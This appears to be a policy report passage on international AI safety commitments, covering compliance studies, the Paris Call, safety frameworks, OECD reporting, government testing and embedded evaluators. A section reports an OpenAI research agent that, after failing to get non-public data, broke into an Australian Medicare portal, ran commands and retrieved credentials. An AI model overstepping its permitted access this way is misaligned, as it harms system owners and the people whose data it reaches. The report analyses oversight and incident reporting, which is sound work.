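To find out what the companies had done, Wang and colleagues turned phrases from the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For the promise on model weights, for example, three indicators covered whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and allows only relevant staff to access them. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, provided enough evidence. Wang and colleagues made 480 judgements across sixteen companies.

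The sixteen companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven scored zero.

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may protect its weights well while saying little about how. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that firms could usually reveal more without harming their security or business. Some promises, such as the one to guard model weights, also had little meaning for several signatories that largely don't develop their own models.

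The six highest scores went to the six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. Both patterns could reflect the pledge, the industry group or large AI developers' tendency to publish more about their models. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether any company changed its behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did differently because of the commitment.

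By that standard the Seoul text was an improvement. Companies pledged one identifiable document by one date, so METR could count the results without devising a 30-part test. Neither pledge provided for anyone to check whether a company was following its own policy.

### New Delhi and the Paris Call

Later summit pledges have not built on that advantage. At New Delhi in February 2026, companies from India and abroad made voluntary commitments to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills, and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. These commitments may be useful, but they do not restrict what a developer may build or release, and they did not replace the Seoul promise about thresholds.

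Severe risks returned to the agenda on 9 November 2026, when President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency presented the declaration as the first to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That somewhat overstates its novelty, since sixteen companies had made international commitments at Seoul two years earlier. The declaration is unusual because heads of government and chief executives signed the same text.

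The list of signatories changed during the first two days. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including Bengio's LawZero. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted Sakana AI without explanation. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

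Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but that the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Representatives of the UN and the OECD attended. The German news agency dpa noted in *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* that the French list of participants included no official EU representatives, even though the EU has the most developed AI law of any of the governments involved.

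Only five of the twenty Seoul signatories were on the first Paris list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia were absent. They may join later, and staying out does not release them from their Seoul commitments. But a developer that signs the new declaration can expect several of its strongest competitors not to be bound by it, which makes expensive promises harder to keep.

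The developers' promises vary in firmness. They "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to put in place ways of shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. The Seoul commitments contained nothing as specific about a shutdown mechanism. Covering internal use matters because a model can cause harm before customers have access to it. The developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a developer could comply without changing its practices. They only "acknowledge" the risk of safeguards being removed from open-weight models.

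The Paris signatories promised to have a shutdown mechanism but did not agree on any level of risk at which a developer must use it. At Seoul, companies at least had to write down their own risk thresholds and promise to stop if they could not stay below them. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thinks the Paris declaration lacks effective enforcement.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the Élysée's announcement includes no schedule for carrying out the promises and no system of sanctions, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce them. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. That could make outside checking much easier than it was after Seoul, because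 researchers could compare results as well as documents. Nobody has yet said who will run the repository or when it will open. The signatories also agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for serious incidents "would help".

The next obvious opportunity to add dates to the pledges is Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to make AI prominent. Countries may still find it difficult to agree on common checks. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

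The toughest language in the Paris Call concerns "strict compliance", overseen by national authorities, with safety standards that those authorities set or recognise. For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the main national authority is the US government, which attended the meeting but did not sign.

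## Persuasion through repeated contact

A summit pledge depends on outsiders noticing when a company breaks it, but international bodies might also influence developers by changing the minds of the people who attend their meetings. A manager who comes to believe that a dangerous model should not be released may hold it back even when no journalist or campaigner is watching. Political scientists call it socialisation when contact with a group leads an actor to accept the group's norms.

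### Mimicry, social influence and persuasion

In *Social States*, Johnston distinguishes three ways this can happen. He uses them to study China's participation in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000, and to explain why a state might cooperate when doing so does not serve its material power.

In mimicry, a newcomer copies the other members because that is the quickest way to cope with an unfamiliar setting. A developer that has never written a safety framework might use a rival's as a template without asking whether the rival's thresholds make sense. In social influence, members act out of concern for their status. The same developer might publish a framework because its chief executive would be embarrassed to arrive at a summit without one, even if he thinks the document is pointless.

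Persuasion changes what the member believes. Suppose government testers show a company's scientists that a model gives more help with a pathogen than the company's own tests detected, and the scientists conclude that their tests were too weak. They will probably keep using better tests after the meetings end.

Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, similarly distinguishes role playing from what he calls normative suasion. People who play a role learn what the group expects and behave accordingly while they belong to it, whereas people who have undergone normative suasion accept the norm as right. Either process could lead a developer to adopt a commitment, but role playing is less likely to maintain it, since a company can stop caring what a forum's members think just when a safeguard becomes expensive.

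### Evidence from the European Commission

Socialisation should be easy to find in the European Commission, the EU's executive, because it recruits its own staff with little national interference and its rules require them to put the European interest first. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, reasoned that if the Commission cannot change its officials' views, weaker bodies are unlikely to do better.

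She analysed 198 questionnaires from the Commission's most senior officials, 105 from a 1996 survey and 93 from a 2002 survey. The officials were more pro-European than other people. Across thirteen policy areas, their support for making decisions at the European level averaged 65 percent, compared with 56 percent among national elites and 53 percent among the public.

Time spent in the Commission explained little of this. On a seven-point scale of support for supranational government, each year of service added 0.014 points, or one point in 71 years, which was too little to distinguish from zero. National background mattered far more. With other factors held equal, officials from strongly federal countries scored about 5.7 and those from strongly centralised ones about 3.8. Length of service had a larger effect on the 78 officials who had joined before they were 30, adding 0.077 points a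 year, or one point in about thirteen years.

Hooghe compared people with different lengths of service, so she could not observe anyone's views changing. *Do International Institutions Matter?* (Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues, 2018) followed individuals by linking anonymous answers to surveys in 2008 and 2014. It found 165 respondents whose age, gender, nationality, education, department and year of entry all matched.

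Between the surveys, the Commission had split or merged several departments, and many staff in the split departments saw the change as hostile. If daily contact with colleagues had been shaping officials' views, breaking up those working relationships should have interrupted or reversed the process. Murdoch and colleagues therefore compared officials in reorganised departments with the rest. They concluded that the Commission does influence its staff's values, and that the strength of the effect depends on gender and age at entry.

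This is better evidence of influence than a single survey, but the influence looks modest. Most officials' answers changed little in six years. An official angry about a reorganisation might also turn against the Commission even if it had never socialised her. Murdoch and colleagues accept that their surveys probably detect only the shallower kind of change, in which officials add new beliefs to their older values and keep them only while they remain members. Checkel (2004), in *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation*, also saw little evidence of officials "going native" in EU institutions.

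### Who in a company would be persuaded

These officials worked full time for an international body, most of them for years. Company employees have far less contact with such bodies. The UN's Global Dialogue, for example, meets for at most two days a year. The employees with the most exposure are policy staff, who follow the negotiations between summits, and safety researchers, who work with government testers. But executives and product teams decide whether to release a model, and the product teams may never have met a foreign official. Policy staff and researchers who are persuaded must therefore persuade the executives and product teams.

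Hooghe's account of when socialisation works suggests that persuading developers through repeated contact will be difficult. An organisation shapes its members most when it controls their life chances, and employees' pay and promotion depend on the developer, not on a summit. People also tend to absorb the norms of their own unit, so a safety team and a product team in the same company can hold different views. Self-interest is likely to prevail when a decision has large, measurable material consequences, as the timing of a major release does. A general belief in international cooperation is easier to spread because it rarely reduces a company's sales.

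The selection effect applies to individual attendees as well as to companies, because companies choose whom to send. A researcher who volunteers for a safety summit was probably already worried about severe risks, so her views afterward are weak evidence of the meeting's influence.

A persuaded researcher who moves to a rival may take a practice with her, but her old employer is likely to keep it only if she had turned it into a written procedure with a budget and someone responsible for it. An international body that wants lasting influence should therefore ask companies to change their procedures, as the Seoul text did when it required them to assign staff and resources. It should also expect more from small technical groups that meet often and in private than from large summits, because the groups' members have time to argue over evidence.

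### How alike safety frameworks have become

If contact spreads norms among developers, their safety frameworks should become more alike, and in outline they are similar. METR compared the twelve published frameworks in force in December 2025 on nine elements. The three oldest, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, contain all nine elements. The table shows how many of the nine later frameworks contain each one.

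| Element | Later frameworks with it (out of nine) | Did the Seoul text ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 9 | Yes |
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 9 | Yes |
| A process for updating the framework | 9 | Partly |
| Security for model weights | 8 | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 6 | Yes |
| A timetable for testing | 6 | Partly |
| Conditions for halting release | 6 | Yes |
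| Conditions for halting development | 5 | Yes |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 4 | No |

The elements that every company includes are mostly the least restrictive ones. A developer can promise oversight or regular updates and still release what it likes, but a condition for halting development could make it lose its place in the market.

The frameworks also overlap more on some dangers than on others. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, and ten cover cyberattacks. Only six cover AI that automates AI research, and two cover large-scale manipulation.

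The idea behind this template came from METR in 2023, not from governments. When METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, the three it studied already shared most of these elements. Imitation of the early frameworks explains the later ones more simply than persuasion does. The summit gave developers a list of elements to copy and a deadline.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, may explain some finer differences between companies' commitments. All six companies that belonged to it at the end of 2024 promise tests that draw out a model's full abilities, since a careless test can miss abilities that a determined user would find. Of the six companies outside the Forum, only G42 makes the same promise. Similarly, five Forum members cover automated AI research, but only one company outside it, Magic, does.

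The Seoul text includes neither, so it cannot explain the difference. The Forum's guidance on frameworks might explain it, but the Forum's members are also among the largest developers. They have more staff for difficult tests and more reason to worry about automated research, so they might have written similar documents without meeting.

The EU's code of practice and California's law both deal with risk thresholds, so a company that revised its framework in late 2025 may also have been preparing to comply with them.

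### Telling persuasion from imitation

A persuaded company and an imitator can publish identical frameworks, but they should act differently when circumstances change. Hooghe suggests checking whether people's preferences shift when their material incentives do. For developers, a good time to check is when a competitor abandons a costly practice. A company that had merely copied the competitor would probably abandon it too. One that wanted approval would wait to see whether anyone objected, and one that had been persuaded would keep the practice and accept the loss.

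Conduct that rivals and governments cannot see can also help show whether a developer has been persuaded or is only imitating others. A persuaded developer would test the models it uses only inside the company as thoroughly as those it sells, while an imitator would have little reason to do so.

Internal records could provide more direct evidence. They might show who proposed a new test, whether the proposal followed an international meeting, and what evidence changed the decision. If the only recorded argument is that a competitor already runs the test, the company was imitating. If its scientists cite a result from a joint exercise and then design a test that no competitor uses, persuasion is the better explanation. Researchers would also need records from before the meeting to avoid mistaking a long-held view for a new one.

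### Companies also shape the bodies

Companies can also influence governments. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, asking how the industry influences policy, mainly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

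Experts in 15 of the interviews mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and the selective release of information in nine. Experts in seven raised the subtler influence of status, since officials tend to defer to technical experts and some enjoy being close to famous executives. A European interviewee cited a count in which 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

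Some of the experts worried that companies' own safety policies, including Anthropic's, were setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staff member said a large company might want this because, if a law copies what the company already does, it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

The history of safety frameworks partly fits that concern. They began as company policies, then became an international pledge and later Californian law. The governments at Seoul let each company keep setting its own thresholds, which suits developers.

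Influence of this kind is not always harmful. Wei and colleagues use "regulatory capture" only for cases where industry influence produces policy against the public interest, so spreading a useful safety practice would not qualify. Most of their interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The study focuses on one country, so it is better evidence of the methods companies use than of how much they have influenced the summits or the UN.

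The two-way influence also makes socialisation harder to detect. A developer's conduct may match an international text only because governments based the text on what developers were already doing.

### What the executives asked for at Évian

The G7 lunch at Évian in June 2026 brought heads of government together with the people who decide on AI releases. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an "international forum" that would set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. He said companies alone should not shape the technology's future. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, described the consensus as "we need something".

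The executives wanted different things. Brookings reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter".

Earlier meetings may have persuaded the executives that governments should take a larger role, but common standards would also spare their companies from adapting products to many national rules. Brookings calls the standards proposal "obviously self-serving". An executive speaking to presidents and prime ministers has reason to sound responsible whatever he believes, and asking for a forum does not restrict his company until the forum restricts a release. It would be much stronger evidence of persuasion if he asked for an outside body to have the power to delay his own company's next model.

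The developers' later conduct was mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call that November. Google did not, although the United States, which Hassabis had wanted to lead, also stayed out.

Brookings, which lists Google and Meta among its donors, urged the G7 to accept the executives' offer, but said that governments and civil society should help write the standards and that the standards should be enforceable. It warned that purely technical standards would let companies appear accountable and governments appear to be acting.

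Brookings offers two models of enforcement from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and those who do not comply risk being blacklisted in financial markets. National banking regulators enforce the Basel III international capital rules. Brookings would apply the idea mainly to competition, including smaller developers' access to computing power, so governments would still have to agree on what the safety standards should contain. Under this kind of enforcement, a developer would have to follow a standard even if its executives had never accepted the reasons for it.

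## Reporting to international bodies and testing by government institutes

To judge whether a developer is keeping its safety commitments, an international body has to know what the developer does. Developers report their own practices to the OECD and let government safety institutes test some of their models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. All these arrangements are voluntary, so developers largely decide how much outsiders see.

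### Self-reporting through the OECD

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to develop a way of monitoring how companies applied the Hiroshima code of conduct, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations and launched the final version in February 2025. It covers how a company identifies and manages risks and how it marks AI-generated content, along with its governance, disclosures, safety research and contribution to global interests. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* also lists incident reporting. The answers describe general practice, so a developer can explain how it handles incidents without telling the OECD about any particular one.

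The OECD relies on companies to answer truthfully. They must report at least every 12 months and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Participants appear on an OECD web page under the Hiroshima brand. The OECD says this listing is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE Project's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Companies in the UN Global Compact similarly became associated with the UN by filing reports that it did not verify.

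The OECD presented the first reports, from 19 organisations, in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The first-round total later reached 25, according to the OECD's page on the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler second version and said that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, though not all of them may submit reports. The new version was designed partly to attract small companies and businesses that use AI without building large models, so the total could double without any more leading developers taking part.

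Digital Policy Alert lists thirteen companies that committed to the scheme at its launch. Seven are Japanese, including Fujitsu and NTT. The list also includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta, xAI, Mistral AI or the Chinese developers. It may be incomplete, and companies could join later. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks before the scheme existed, so their participation is a clear example of the selection effect.

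*How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) analysed 20 of the first reports. It concluded that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also found that approaches to identifying risks varied widely. The OECD saw in the reports "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency", but one round of reports is not enough to support that conclusion. The 20 organisations had volunteered, there were no earlier reports to compare theirs with, and the analysis had no figures for companies that did not take part.

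A commentary from Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, recommends more structured questions, so that readers can compare companies' answers, and more openness about audits, so that they can distinguish what companies have done from what they intend to do. Both changes would help outsiders judge whether companies maintain their commitments. If a developer answered the same precise question every year, readers could see when it dropped a practice. For example, "How many days passed between finding each incident and telling those affected?" would produce figures that outsiders could compare, while "How do you manage incidents?" is too vague to do so.

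### How governments get access to models

Safety institutes can avoid some of these problems because their staff test the models themselves. But they need the developer's permission, which governments have negotiated separately.

*OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, in The Straits Times, reports that the United States and Britain have arrangements to evaluate models before public release. Singapore's agreement with Anthropic covers technical exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response, but does not give Singapore priority access to unreleased models.

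On 1 April, the Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum it had signed with Anthropic. The company agreed to share its findings on new capabilities and risks and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The arrangement resembles those Anthropic has with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026). In a separate memorandum with the government, Microsoft agreed to technical exchanges and collaborative research with safety institutes. The government describes such arrangements as "high-level, non-legally-binding", so a company could end its cooperation without breaking the law.

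Governments also share what they learn. In May 2026, Australia and Britain agreed to exchange information on emerging risks and the best ways to test AI systems, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The international network of institutes has a similar purpose. Sharing methods can help a new institute avoid poor tests, but it doesn't give the institute access to models. How much British testers can tell their partners about an unreleased model will probably depend on their agreement with its developer.

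Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers tried to defeat its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. A company could truthfully report to the OECD that its model had such safeguards even if they were easy to defeat, so testing them is a much better way to find out whether they work. Amazon's researchers still found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so a good result from an institute means only that its testers did not find a serious weakness in the time they had.

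### Whether testers can delay a release

Under a voluntary agreement, an institute can warn a developer about a model, but the developer decides whether to release it. Some evidence suggests that developers will hold back a model for safety reasons. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, a policy executive at OpenAI, told British MPs the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment, the extent to which it acts as its developers intend, had not progressed enough. He presented this as the company's own finding, so it does not show that a government test can stop a launch.

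Governments have more influence when officials have legal powers. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but only after the launch. A safety institute that finds a serious problem before a launch may need a regulator willing to act on its findings. Similarly, American nuclear operators' own inspectors could turn to a regulator able to close a plant.

Testing before release also misses models that a company never intends to release. A developer may use such a model in its own research or give it tasks on the internet during training, when it may not yet have the safeguards of a finished product. The agent that entered the Australian portal was running on such a model. A government that wants to prevent similar incidents would need access to models during training, or would at least need to require companies to report what goes wrong during it.

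### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access to its staff and systems, could provide access at that earlier stage. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to admit them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about releases, talk to staff and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments.

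Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first partner for in-house AI safety evaluations. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for these evaluations. Anthropic will initially pay for Accenture's work, but it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic has also discussed a role for METR, which would use its own funds.

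On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on evaluators' independence, saying that an evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture appears not to meet this condition, because the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. An evaluator that depends on a developer for other work might soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

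OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms below come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi, which quotes the company and the assessors at length.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months |
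| METR | Misbehaviour by a model in OpenAI's largest training run based on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

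Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the assessors will get less. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This could deter an employee who wants to report a broken commitment without a manager finding out.

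The publication terms are more favourable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If an employee told Apollo that managers had ignored a failed safety test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed the account or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so, and readers would know that something was missing, though they might not know what.

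As thezvi observes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and promises. This is the most serious gap for judging whether developers keep their commitments. METR could find dangerous behaviour in a training run without learning whether managers had broken the company's framework by continuing the run.

Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that there were no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. thezvi thinks the terms fall well short of the promise but considers the partners credible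 and the investigations valuable.

There is no sign that an international body prompted either company's programme. Anthropic traces its programme to Amodei's essay. OpenAI said its agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That accord is a voluntary agreement between developers and the US government. Both companies backed independent evaluation in the Paris Call, but they signed it about two months after their chief executives made the promises. OpenAI completed its four agreements a week after the Paris Call, so the declaration could have affected the timing, but OpenAI's explanation gives no indication that it did.

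Anthropic acknowledges that evaluators have no common standards for access or reporting and no settled source of funding. The international network of safety institutes could write those standards, and governments could pay evaluators from a shared fund so that evaluators would not depend on the companies they examine.

### The breach of an Australian government portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent (a model that can carry out tasks by itself) a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but after failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent ran commands on the system, retrieved internal files and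 wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

The company discovered the breach only because it reviewed earlier training and tests in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The dates below come mainly from government emails in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
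|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have learned of it | 92 |
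| 24 September | The government's announcement makes the breach public | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date of the breach as 18 June and the delay as 84 days, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI took about 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell Australia. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but a deadline for reporting known incidents would have affected only the second. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had waited to learn more of the facts. OpenAI also treated the matter as a technical problem and contacted technical staff. Its email went to an address for security tip-offs from the public, and the government then took nine days to inform its most senior cybersecurity officials.

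The first email also differed from OpenAI's later account. On 10 September the company said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In a 28 September statement, it said the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learned more in between, so the difference doesn't prove that it meant to mislead. The change shows why a company should report early, label its findings as provisional and correct them as the investigation continues.

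Australia relied heavily on OpenAI's own account. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The government had already said, when it announced the breach in September, that it would examine why its own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

### Which promises applied

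OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but they set no deadline for telling a foreign government that a model had entered that government's computers. The Hiroshima scheme came closer because it covers incident reporting. OpenAI had submitted a report under the scheme, but Australia could not learn from a yearly description of OpenAI's practices when to expect a warning.

Kwon's evidence suggests that these commitments provided little guidance in practice. He said OpenAI had been trying to develop "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. If an international commitment had already specified whom to notify and how quickly, the company would have had less need to invent a standard during an incident.

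Public pressure seems to have had more effect. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Altman and criticised the delay in public. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Kwon flew to Sydney on 6 October to apologise in person, although Altman declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time and had recently alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

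This is some evidence that a foreign government can change a developer's conduct when that government has been harmed and can threaten new laws. Whether the change will last is less certain. Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify those affected by an incident even before it fully understood what had happened. Nine days later, his colleague Chris Lehane said the company contacted those affected once it was "confident" that it had identified something. If OpenAI waits until it is confident, it could again spend weeks investigating before it tells anyone.

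### Setting a deadline for incident reports

Lehane was responding to Singapore, which had asked developers to share details of incidents immediately. He promised a prompt warning but no deadline, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. He noted that some governments want a thorough analysis, while others want to be told as soon as the company knows. OpenAI supports national reporting rules that could lead to international standards.

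Governments could satisfy both preferences by requiring a short warning first and a fuller report later. If a rule had required OpenAI to warn Australia within 72 hours of recording the incident on 12 August, Services Australia would have received the warning by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The time limit should start when a company has good reason to suspect an incident, because otherwise the company could delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. Each government would also need a contact point with staff on duty so that warnings are read promptly.

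Australia is moving towards a legal duty of this kind. An official review recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

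Companies would need a duty to search for incidents as well as a duty to report them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, after searching about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and said it had found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. Its agents may have behaved better in Australia, or its search may have missed something. Outsiders cannot tell which without access to the same records.

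Counting reported incidents can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. In a hypothetical example, one developer has 100 incidents and finds 80 percent of them, while another has 200 and finds 20 percent. If both report everything they find, the first reports 80 and the second reports 40, so the second appears safer despite having twice as many incidents.

Regulators could reduce this problem by setting minimum standards for monitoring and letting outside evaluators search a sample of each company's records. They could also punish concealment and late reports more severely than incidents a company finds and discloses promptly. The Australian review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Such an offence could encourage better safeguards, but companies would have less reason to search thoroughly for incidents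 if they expected every report to lead to prosecution.

### When a developer withdraws access

Even limited access can help a developer that wants to improve. Testers can find weaknesses that its own staff missed, and embedded evaluators can question decisions while there is still time to change them. Access is less useful against a developer that has decided to break a commitment, because the developer can narrow an evaluator's task or let an agreement expire.

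Evaluators who want a company to invite them back also have reason to be cautious in their criticism. OpenAI and Transluce, for instance, plan a second assessment in early 2027 with broader access to models and tests. That prospect could encourage Transluce to cooperate fully, but OpenAI could also withhold the access after a critical report.

An international body could make withdrawal more visible even without the power to prevent it. It could publish the terms of each access agreement, including the end date, and require developers that sign its pledges to announce any refusal or early termination. Evaluators could list the questions they could not investigate, as Apollo plans to do. Customers and governments would then be less likely to mistake a narrow assessment for a general certification of safety.

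Publicity would not solve the problem if the developer's home government blocked access, as the US order against Anthropic would have allowed. Australia's planned penalties could make it expensive for a developer to refuse an independent check, but they would not bind the US government.

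## Competition and the weakening of pledges to pause

A developer that finds a safety commitment too burdensome can openly replace it with a weaker one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had by June 2026 each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally as a model approached a danger threshold. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, so their conduct is the best available test of whether developers keep such promises once they become burdensome.

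### How the pledges changed

| Developer | Earlier pledge | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause the training of more powerful models if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: no promise to pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor |
| OpenAI | December 2023: continue developing a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "high" or lower | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
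| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or release on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards are not ready | February 2025: its own measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model if it cannot reduce a critical risk | By June 2026: weaker, in the judgement of the institute's reviewers |

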